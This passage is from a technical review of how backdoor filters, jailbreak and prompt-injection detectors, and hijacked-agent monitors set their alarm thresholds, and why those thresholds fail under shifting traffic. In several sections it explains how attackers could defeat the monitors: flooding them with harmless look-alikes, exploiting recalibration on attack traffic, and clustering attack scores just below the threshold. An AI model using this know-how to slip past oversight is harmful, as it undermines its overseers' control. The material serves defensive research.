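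Pu and colleagues use neither clean data nor an outside model. They found that a tampered image usually keeps its predicted class when they disturb part of it, because the trigger dominates the prediction. Their method uses this to find a few clean images, then trains the model to misclassify them while still training on the rest. It repeats this until the model recognises little except the trigger. It then assumes that the images the model misclassifies are clean, and trains a new model on them. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 0.5%, compared with 92.6% for fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images. Their theoretical argument applies when there are about as many tampered images as clean ones, but only 5% of the images in these experiments were tampered with, so the evidence for the method is mainly empirical.

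### Twenty-two verified images

SAGE, the method from Han and colleagues, uses a very small trusted set that includes known bad examples. On CIFAR-10 it has 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two tampered ones. A network trained on a separate image collection turns every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The score of a training image i is

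gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j)) × gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j))

where j runs over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a tampered image and 0 for a clean one, sim measures similarity, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With 20 clean images and two tampered ones, each tampered image must then carry on average ten times the weight of a clean one. The method doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit to them as an ordinary classifier would.

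Han and colleagues first tested attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. These attacks alter 500 of the 50,000 training images almost invisibly and leave the labels correct. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 altered images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. SAGE was weaker against four backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of images with the trigger.

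In the same tests, META-SIFT found only 24 to 105 of the 500 tampered images, and attacks still succeeded in 15% to 60% of trials. This is compatible with its perfect results because Han and colleagues used it for a different job. Zeng and colleagues kept the 1,000 images that META-SIFT ranked as cleanest, whereas Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 it ranked lowest and trained on the other 49,000. A method can rank clean images at the top without ranking most of the tampered ones at the bottom.

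The balance of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number. With images drawn at random instead of two from each class, SAGE needed about five tampered examples, rather than two, to find most of the rest. It also removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with around 200 with a balanced set. If a class has no verified clean example, the only similar example for its clean images to match may be a tampered one.

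The figure of 22 leaves out the work of finding the two tampered examples. If 1% of the data is tampered, a defender has to examine about 200 random images to find two, and must look very carefully because inspectors miss most alterations of this kind. The two examples must also resemble the attack's other images, which an attacker could prevent by making the tampered images more varied. Han and colleagues did not test this, or what happens if one of the 20 "clean" images is tampered.

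### From images to language models

Han and colleagues say that data other than images would need a separate evaluation, and Zeng and colleagues leave such data to future work. The exact contamination levels at which each defence failed are therefore unlikely to apply to a language model.

The reasons for some of the failures apply more widely. If a repair set for a language model contained conversations with the trigger phrase and the attacker's preferred answer, training on them would reinforce the backdoor. Even a clean repair set could leave the backdoor in place if none of its conversations contained the trigger.

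Reconstructing a trigger is probably harder in text than in images. A search can adjust pixels gradually, but it has to replace words one at a time, and the trigger may not be a particular phrase. One of the backdoors in Keenan and colleagues' experiments responded to any biography that implied the user was a software engineer.

META-SIFT and the CLIP-guided defence also require every example to have one label from a short list, which conversations don't have. A developer could instead check whether a trusted language model assigns a low probability to a training answer, but many good answers also get low probabilities, especially on specialist subjects.

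Just as SAGE needs balanced examples, Checkervarty's probes for instruction-following in language models needed examples of each kind of failure. If the invented assistant's verified set had no toxicology questions, a similarity-based filter might delete harmless toxicology conversations from the training data, however many coding conversations the set contained.

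## Thresholds tested on agent tasks and real user traffic

Researchers can check whether a threshold carries over to new cases by setting it on one dataset and counting false alarms on another. When Schirmer and colleagues drew both datasets from the same source, their simple thresholds kept false alarms within the allowed limit. Thresholds have done much worse when agents faced new tasks or real users wrote the prompts.

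### Counting tasks instead of steps

Each step or retry gives an agent's monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If a harmless task offers n independent chances, each with a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per chance, the rate that Gao gives for ten chances, 40.1%, falls to 22.6% with five and rises to 64.2% with twenty.

Alarms at different steps are rarely independent, since the steps of a task share the same instructions and documents. With ten steps and a 5% alarm rate per step, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if alarms always occurred on all ten steps together, to 50%, if no task ever had more than one. A developer who knows only the rate per step can't tell where in that range the monitor falls, and scoring more steps only measures the 5% more precisely.

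Gao therefore calibrates on whole tasks. For each task, the method keeps only the highest score among the harmless steps, because that score decides whether the task sets off any alarm. It then ranks these scores to set the threshold. A hundred tasks with ten steps each provide 1,000 scores but only 100 independent examples, so the minimum of 59 examples for a 5% budget means 59 tasks.

### Four tests with the thresholds fixed first

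Gao applied this method in four tests. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration cases, requiring 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within budget. The thresholds were fixed before Gao applied them to the test cases, but earlier results on the same benchmarks were known for two of the tests (high-stakes inputs and refusals).

The test on high-stakes inputs used data from McKenzie and colleagues. In the refusal test, the monitor had to predict, before a small Llama model wrote anything, whether the model would refuse a request. The other two tests used agents. AgentDojo is a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as banking or sending messages, while an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. The monitor had to predict, just after the agent read the hidden instructions, whether the agent would carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench,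 an agent operated a customer-management website, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would fail.

The table shows results for monitors that read activations. A false alarm here is an alarm on a case without the predicted outcome, whether or not that outcome is harmful.

| Test | Calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
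|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both budgets, and none did. Combining the activations with a monitor that reads text raised detection of high-stakes inputs to 64.2% and 74.2% at the two budgets.

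### Why the thresholds failed

Gao separates three causes that a single detection rate would not distinguish: too few calibration cases, overlapping scores, and a mismatch between calibration and deployment.

Certifying a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29 independent cases, but Gao had only 23 from ST-WebAgentBench. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as no result rather than as a false-alarm rate of zero. A developer who counted actions instead of tasks might have missed the shortage, since the test runs alone contained 2,237 actions.

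Gao could have set a threshold from 23 cases under the weaker conformal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. If Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate would have had about a 9% chance of exceeding 10% and a 31% chance of exceeding 5%.

High-stakes inputs had enough cases to set a threshold, but the small number of cases probably still reduced detections. With 69 cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold had to be the highest score among those cases, which gives an average false-alarm rate of only 1.4%.

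For refusals at a 5% budget, the main problem was that too many of the requests the model refused scored no higher than ones it answered. Gao also tried a simple threshold without the safety margin that 95% confidence requires, and detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so more calibration cases could have added little.

A better score can help with overlap even if its AUROC is no higher. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the result is only suggestive. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection to 57.4%.

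The AgentDojo results show the effect of a mismatch between calibration and test cases. At the 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so it should have flagged about 5% of similar cases, or about four of the 75 test cases that could produce a false alarm. It flagged 14 (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging 14 or more would have been about 0.2%.

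The two groups came from the same benchmark, with the same agent and type of attack, but used different user tasks. The difference in tasks was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold. False alarms can also cluster in one kind of task. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

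The AgentDojo figures are rough. With 75 cases, a measured rate of 18.7% is compatible with a true rate between 10.6% and 29.3%. Gao had planned for 40 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker but got 38. In all the harmless attempts, the agent had read an attacker's instructions and ignored them, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt a task with no attack.

The results also depend on what counts as one case. Gao let the agent try each AgentDojo task ten times and treated the ten attempts as a single case, which suits a system that retries. When Gao used only one attempt per task, many tasks had no harmless attempt, and only four of the ten single-attempt versions had enough calibration cases for a 5% threshold. At the 10% budget, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt Gao used. A company whose agent tries each task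 once would have to calibrate and test again on single attempts.

### Hijacked agents in unfamiliar domains

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) also fixed thresholds before testing. Its detectors read the record of an agent's tool calls, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment, and flag sessions that an attacker seems to have taken over. The paper set the main threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, which did not directly limit false alarms.

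One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions, which resemble attacks, moved the share of alarms that were correct from as low as 3.9% to as high as 11.7%. A false-alarm rate from a test set therefore applies only to that set's mix of easy and difficult cases. The share of attacks was between 16% and 86% in the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, and none of them varied it.

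Their thresholds also failed when they trained detectors on some domains, such as banking and e-mail, and tested them on another. This was partly because some detectors had not been trained to handle unfamiliar tools. But the threshold also shifted for a detector that reads the name and content of each tool call as text, so a change of domain alone can shift the threshold.

Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than guessing on recorded AgentDojo sessions, where their AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52. New calibration data can correct a threshold when a detector still ranks unsafe sessions above safe ones. These detectors no longer did, so they would have needed new reference data.

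### Two hundred curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the same problem on chatbots. They ran five detectors on four small open models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how improbable the text of a prompt is. They calibrated each detector for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages.

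MTK is a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and malicious reference prompts. On new prompts from Dolly, the kind of data used to set the threshold, its false-alarm rate was close to 5% on the one model checked. On ToxicChat, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. At 27.2%, the hypothetical assistant would raise about 272,000 false alarms a day instead of the 50,000 its developers planned for.

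The other detectors had the same problem. Of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models, 19 exceeded the 5% budget on both ToxicChat and WildChat. The exception, the HiddenDetect detector on Mistral, stayed within budget but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

With 200 prompts, chance alone would have pushed the measured rate above 5% for some thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that it should rarely push the rate above about 9%. Most of the rates were still above that after a correction for testing so many combinations.

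They also tested whether the Dolly set's small size caused the false alarms. They recalibrated MTK on groups of ToxicChat prompts the same size as the Dolly set, and the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The difference therefore came from the kind of prompt.

Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, one reason may be that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts. The researchers removed duplicates, so no calibration prompt was used to build the score, but a score built partly on Dolly prompts may still be lower for other prompts from Dolly.

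However, a collection that causes few false alarms in one monitor can cause many in another. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector of jailbreaks and hidden instructions whose threshold had to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% on validation data. In one version, the false alarm rate on test texts was 6%, and most of the false alarms came from Dolly and a collection of yes-or-no questions.

### What recalibration costs

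Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This mostly brought the false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts back to around 5%, but the monitors missed many more attacks at the higher thresholds. The table shows results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
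|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The higher detection rates depended on a false-alarm rate above what the developer had accepted. If a paper had set the threshold on curated prompts and tested it only on attacks, it would have reported the 95.4% detection rate but missed the 19.8% false-alarm rate on ordinary users' prompts. When thresholds were calibrated on real users' prompts with a 1% limit on false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though the best average AUROC was 0.962.

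These averages include some near-total failures. One family, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and adds a suffix chosen to defeat the model's safety training. On Llama-3, MTK ranked SAA prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of them at the recalibrated 5% threshold. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

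On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Almost all the SAA prompts must have scored just below the threshold. When an attack family's scores cluster like this, a small calibration error can make the monitor miss most of the attacks instead of catching nearly all of them.

The attacks were published ones whose authors hadn't designed them to evade these detectors. Attackers who knew about a detector would probably do better.

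### Changing the reference set

If an attack scores below the threshold, a developer might add examples of it to the reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. They then rebuilt the detector and recalibrated it for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Model | SAA caught, original set | SAA caught, changed set | Other 11 families caught, original set | Other 11 families caught, changed set |
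|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, the change made SAA much easier to detect but reduced average detection of the other families by about five to seven percentage points. On Mistral, it worsened detection of both SAA and the other families. As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones. This did not improve SAA detection on any model, so the gains came from the new prompts' style. But on Llama-2, the control reduced detection of the other families just as much, so that loss may be unrelated to SAA.

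The trade-off follows from how MTK works. At each layer of the model, MTK checks how malicious reference prompts rank among the nearest harmless ones, then flags prompts whose ranking pattern is unusual for harmless text. Replacing a quarter of the malicious references changes these patterns for every prompt, including harmless ones, so the threshold moves too. MTK's score measures how unusual a prompt is, which isn't quite the same as how malicious it is. On three of the models, for example, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did.

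Randomly choosing different reference prompts can matter as much as making a deliberate change. With the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across randomly drawn reference sets. MTK's published settings included one random draw for each model, and these draws ranked first or second among about 50 by average AUROC. Nobody has shown why, but a developer who drew a new set should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

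A few faulty examples can also affect the ranking. The malicious pool contained three prompts with formatting errors. On Llama-2, MTK ranked SAA prompts better when more of the three were in the reference set. A careful reviewer would have removed these errors, but replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary malicious ones made the ranking worse.

### One collection of real conversations against another

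Real users' prompts are better than curated ones for calibrating thresholds, but they also differ from one service to another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, two sets of real users' prompts, than from the curated Dolly set to either. The transfer between ToxicChat and WildChat was still inexact.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) made a similar comparison with a much larger calibration set. Karne set thresholds for seven monitors, including text classifiers and activation probes, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts.

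With 10,000 prompts, about 100 lie above a 1% threshold, so chance should move the true rate by only about a tenth of its value, which is too little to explain a rate two or three times too high. The collections differed in language, for example, with about 46% of WildChat prompts in English compared with 79% of LMSYS prompts. In LMSYS, 28% of prompts also contained markers in place of personal details. Karne didn't test which differences mattered.

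The choice of collection greatly affected detection. Karne used 344 harmful requests that the protected model answered when they were worded indirectly. The classifier Qwen3Guard caught 99 of them with the WildChat threshold but only 14 with the LMSYS threshold. Both thresholds met a 1% budget on real conversations, so a company choosing between the two collections would have had no obvious reason to prefer one.

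### Harmless by assumption

Karne left out WildChat conversations that the dataset marked as toxic and treated the rest as benign. Tehabsim and colleagues also relied on automatic labels for WildChat. Nobody had checked by hand that these conversations were harmless. Labeling harmful conversations as benign affects the threshold, and so does labeling benign ones as harmful.

If the filter misses harmful prompts in the calibration set, they usually raise the threshold, as other contamination does. Missed prompts in the test set count as false alarms when the monitor correctly flags them.

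The filter can also remove harmless prompts that look toxic, such as a question about the plot of a violent film. A safety monitor would probably also give many of these prompts high scores, so removing them makes the threshold too low. Blind trimming had the same effect in Bashari and colleagues' experiments.

These errors may affect some results more than others. Mislabelled prompts could explain MTK's 27.2% false-alarm rate on ToxicChat only if more than a fifth of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak from WildChat, the false-alarm rates hardly changed. The gap between 1% on WildChat and 2.0% to 3.6% on LMSYS is less certain, because a few harmful prompts in every hundred could account for all of it.

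Reading the flagged prompts would settle much of this with little effort, since a 1% threshold flags only about 100 prompts in a collection of 10,000. Reviewers would still have to agree on what counts as harmful, and they would learn nothing about the harmless prompts that the filter had already removed.

Public logs also cover only some kinds of traffic. WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot and let researchers publish their conversations, and the releases used to study changes over time cover April 2023 to September 2024. A company whose customers now give an agent access to their e-mail can learn from such logs that thresholds differ between populations, but it can't use them to predict its own false-alarm rate.

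### Mathematics and summaries

A threshold can drift within a single service if users start asking for different kinds of work. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) measured this for a monitor that looks for active backdoors. Many services speed up a large language model by having a small one propose the next few word pieces, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If a backdoor changes what the large model would write, the large model should reject more proposals. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the acceptance rate is unusually low.

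The normal rate depends on the task. The harmless requests covered school mathematics problems, summaries of news articles, chat and programming, and the rate averaged about 0.83 for mathematics but about 0.68 for summaries. A mathematical solution leaves fewer sensible choices for the next word than a summary does.

This difference of 0.15 is nearly as large as the average fall in acceptance rate, 0.165, when the backdoor's hidden behaviour was to write insecure code. A threshold strict enough to catch that change in a service used for mathematics could flag many ordinary summaries, while one low enough to accept those summaries could miss the same change in mathematics.

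The ranking held up much better than the threshold. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the AUROC was at least 0.965 on chat, mathematics and programming, and 0.874 on summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the signal persists but the threshold has to be set on representative traffic. They show that the scores shift between tasks but don't report how many false alarms a threshold from one task would raise on another.

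Short answers are another source of drift. Among harmless requests, the 5% with the lowest acceptance rates had a median answer of two word pieces, compared with 113 overall. With so few proposals, one or two rejections can make the rate look abnormal. A company that started using its model for yes-or-no questions could get more false alarms even if the topics stayed the same.

### Twenty-four weeks of traffic

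Traffic also changes from week to week even when the service stays the same. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied monitors for model extraction, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. An attacker can spread the questions over many accounts, so the monitors look for groups of accounts with unusually similar questions. Khilar tested them on WildChat, treating each IP address as an account.

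With thresholds set once on early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitors raised an alarm in 12% of later harmless weeks. That these weeks were harmless is also an assumption, based on Khilar not having planted an attack in them. The later weeks included users with more extreme habits than any in the early weeks, and the subjects people asked about had changed.

Making artificial calibration weeks by mixing accounts from different times also failed. Ordinary users sometimes behave alike at the same time, for example when hundreds of students have the same homework. Mixing accounts breaks up these groups, so the artificial weeks contain fewer of them than real weeks do, and the threshold ends up too low. Calibrating on whole past weeks worked better.

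The evidence is then counted in weeks, for the same reason that evidence about an agent is counted in tasks. Khilar tested 960 groups of accounts from 24 weeks and found no false alarms. If the groups had been independent, this result would have shown with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.3%. But groups from the same week are not independent, because they share the same homework and news, so the 24 weeks without an alarm show only that the rate is below about 12%.

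By the same calculation, certifying a 1% weekly rate with 95% confidence would take 299 independent harmless weeks, or almost six years of traffic. Collecting more data each week would not shorten that time. The users and the model would change long before then, so the early weeks would no longer represent current traffic.

Finally, Khilar froze the whole method and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design it, this time setting the thresholds from all the preceding weeks. In the main version of the test, the three principal detectors had false alarm rates of 1.8% to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the nominal rate. That advice is approximate, because even a perfect record over 17 weeks would only have shown that the rate was below about 16%.

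## Detecting a shift and recalibrating without trusted examples

When traffic changes, the company's trusted set still reflects the old traffic, and nobody has checked the new requests. The company could recalibrate on them anyway by setting the threshold so that the monitor flags the highest-scoring 1%. This would bring the alarm rate back to 1% no matter what the requests contained.

Suppose attackers start sending the invented assistant automated requests that make up 2% of its traffic and score higher than anything harmless. The old threshold catches all of them, and alarms rise from about 1% of traffic to about 3%. If the company recalibrates on this traffic to bring alarms back to about 1%, the new threshold falls in the middle of the attack's scores, and the monitor catches only half of the attack. If the attack made up 10% of traffic, the monitor would catch only a tenth of it. Ten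 planted examples can control a threshold in the same way, but here the attackers don't need to plant any, because the company is calibrating on the attack itself.

The extra alarms could also come from biology students, and then a higher threshold would be correct. As with the two clusters of equal size, unlabelled requests alone can't show which explanation is true.

Recalibrating without the flagged requests sets the threshold too low, as blind trimming did. After ten rounds, the monitor would flag about 9.6% of harmless traffic.

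### Noticing that traffic has changed

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm for shifts that needs no labels. It watches the scores of a safety classifier and compares the latest 100 or 200 with a fixed set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)| over all scores s

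Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 2% of the reference scores and 20% of the recent ones are above 0.5, D is at least 0.18.

Leong used four classifiers: the small text classifiers DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the larger language models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, it went off about 40 prompts after the change on average. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream, and none failed because the alarm missed the change.

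These changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless. In a simulation that mixed old and new prompts, the alarm detected the new ones 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. An attack that makes up 2% of the assistant's traffic can change D by at most 0.02, while two samples of 100 scores from the same traffic differ by about 0.12 by chance. A test that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. However, its false-alarm rate on varied harmless traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

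The alarm can also miss attacks that fool the classifier, because it uses only the classifier's scores. Leong tested it with 22 harmful prompts with added suffixes that had made DeBERTa rate them as safe. The alarm detected the change in 2 of 40 runs using DeBERTa's scores, and in 14 of 40 using Llama Guard's scores, which remained high for most of these prompts.

More varied harmless traffic can also set off the shift alarm. Leong measured this only for DeBERTa, using a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The alarm's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating it on a sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. But Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. The selection of harmless traffic therefore depended partly on the classifier's own scores, which a company can't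 rely on when it suspects an attack.

### Reweighting the old examples

If only the mix of requests has changed, the old trusted set may still be usable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight w(x), the density of such requests in the new traffic divided by their density in the old. For a monitor, the conformal p-value of a new request x with score s becomes

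p = (w(x) + the total weight of calibration requests scoring at least s) / (w(x) + the total weight of all calibration requests)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The false-alarm rate stays within budget on average as long as the weights are correct, any given request is as likely to be harmful as before, and the new traffic contains no kind of request that was absent from the old. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift.

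Suppose students sent ten of the company's 1,000 calibration requests, and their share of traffic has since risen from 1% to 5%. Each student's request now has a weight of 5, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.96. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula for the effective sample size:

n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This gives about 861, but the threshold depends on far fewer requests. A 1% budget allows a total weight of only about ten above the threshold, and two of the ten students' requests already weigh that much. The monitor therefore can't flag anything that scores below the second-highest of those ten requests. If the old set had contained no students' requests, no weights could have made up for their absence.

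The company can estimate the weights without harm labels by training a classifier to tell new requests from old ones. If the classifier gives a request probability q of being new, the request's weight is q/(1 − q), up to a constant that cancels out. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They shifted the data artificially and aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage was 82.2% with ordinary conformal prediction, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

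The formula includes the request's own weight, which can prevent a safety monitor from flagging an attack. If an attack makes one kind of request 20 times as common as before, each such request has a weight of about 20 and a p-value of at least 20/1,020, or about 2%. A monitor with a 1% budget could then never flag that kind of request, however high it scored, so harmless users who ask similar questions would be protected but the attack would get through.

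Attackers can also break the assumptions by adapting. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift treats the new distribution as fixed in advance and independent of the calibration data. Attackers who keep rewording a request until it gets past the threshold are responding to the calibration data, which set the threshold.

Leong tried a version of the method on the four safety classifiers, using 300 harmless prompts for calibration and representing each prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 activations. For three of the classifiers, the model meant to estimate the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so all the weights fell to 0.1, the lowest value Leong allowed. Equal weights contain no information about the shift, so the method reverted to almost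 ordinary calibration without any warning. The effective sample size was 300, its maximum, which would normally look reassuring.

Part of the cause is having too many activations for so few prompts. Leong randomly split harmless prompts into "old" and "new" groups with no real difference between them. Using Text-Moderation's activations, the model separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did barely better than chance on other prompts.

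Reducing the activations to 32 numbers per prompt partly fixed the problem. On new jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. With 128 numbers, the weights for both collapsed again. Leong measured this recovery only for jailbreaks. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts all counted as harmful, which is not the kind of shift the theory covers. A system can also raise its coverage by answering "could be either" more often, and Leong did not measure how often that happened.

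### Limiting the damage from an unknown shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound on the error rate that works without density ratios. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, with higher weights for examples that are probably similar to the new case. Barber and colleagues describe these examples as more "trusted", but they mean that the examples are similar, not that someone has checked them for harm. If the examples are independent,

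false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 × Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of example i and the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A change in subject matter that doesn't change the score distribution adds nothing to the bound.

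The bound is loose for small false-alarm budgets. If biology students start sending 5% of the assistant's harmless requests, the distance is at most 0.05. With equal weights and a 1% budget, the bound only shows that the false-alarm rate is below about 11%, although the rate in the earlier example was about 2%. Barber and colleagues point out that an additive term can be a large increase when the target error rate is very low. The company also can't measure the distance without harmless requests from the new traffic.

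To handle changes over time, Barber and colleagues multiply an example's weight by a constant ρ, slightly below 1, each time a newer example arrives. If the traffic changed suddenly k examples ago, the old examples add at most ρᵏ to the error rate. If the distribution drifts by at most ε with each example, the drift adds at most 2ε/(1 − ρ).

In tests on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, weighting all the data equally gave 85.2% coverage and weighting recent data more heavily gave 89.0%, against a target of 90%. After shuffling removed the drift, both methods came close to 90%.

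Recency weights are less useful after a sudden change. A monitor limited to a 1% false-alarm rate can raise alarms only if ρ is above 0.99. Keeping the extra error below one percentage point then takes at least 459 checked harmless examples from after the change. A company with that many could calibrate on them alone. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee an error rate without further assumptions if a new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data.

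### Learning from feedback

A company that finds out whether its alarms were correct can adjust the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the budget after every case. Let αₜ be the budget in use at step t and α the long-run target. Applied to the false alarms of a monitor, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

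where errₜ is 1 if harmless request t set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how quickly the budget changes. A false alarm makes the monitor stricter about what it flags, and each harmless request that passes makes it slightly less strict.

After T harmless requests, the average false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of requests, even one chosen by an attacker. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the limit is 199/T. The rate is therefore certain to be within half a percentage point of the target after about 40,000 harmless requests, roughly an hour of the assistant's traffic.

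That step size suits their 10% target better than it would a target of 1%. If αₜ started at 1%, two false alarms in quick succession would cut it to about 0.01%, and a monitor with a calibration set of 1,000 could not raise any alarm until αₜ recovered. A step a tenth as large would avoid this but take about ten times as long to guarantee the same accuracy.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-price movements. A fixed budget failed badly for some companies, including the mortgage firm Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90%. In that test, the correct answer was available every day from market data, but for the assistant, someone has to decide which alarms were false. The company can reasonably count unflagged requests as harmless, because nearly all of them are, but reviewers would still have to read about 10,000 alarms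 a day.

If the company skipped the review and counted every alarm as false, the rule would hold the total alarm rate at 1%. An attack would then raise the threshold, as it does when the company recalibrates on recent traffic.

Careful review does not fully solve this. Attackers could send 10,000 harmless toxicology questions a day, padded to score higher than their real attacks. Reviewers would correctly label these alarms false, but the alarms would still use up the whole 1% budget. The threshold would then rise above the real attacks' scores, so the monitor would miss them even though the long-run guarantee still held.

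*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A monitor can satisfy it with a burst of false alarms followed by a quiet period, during which an attack could get through.

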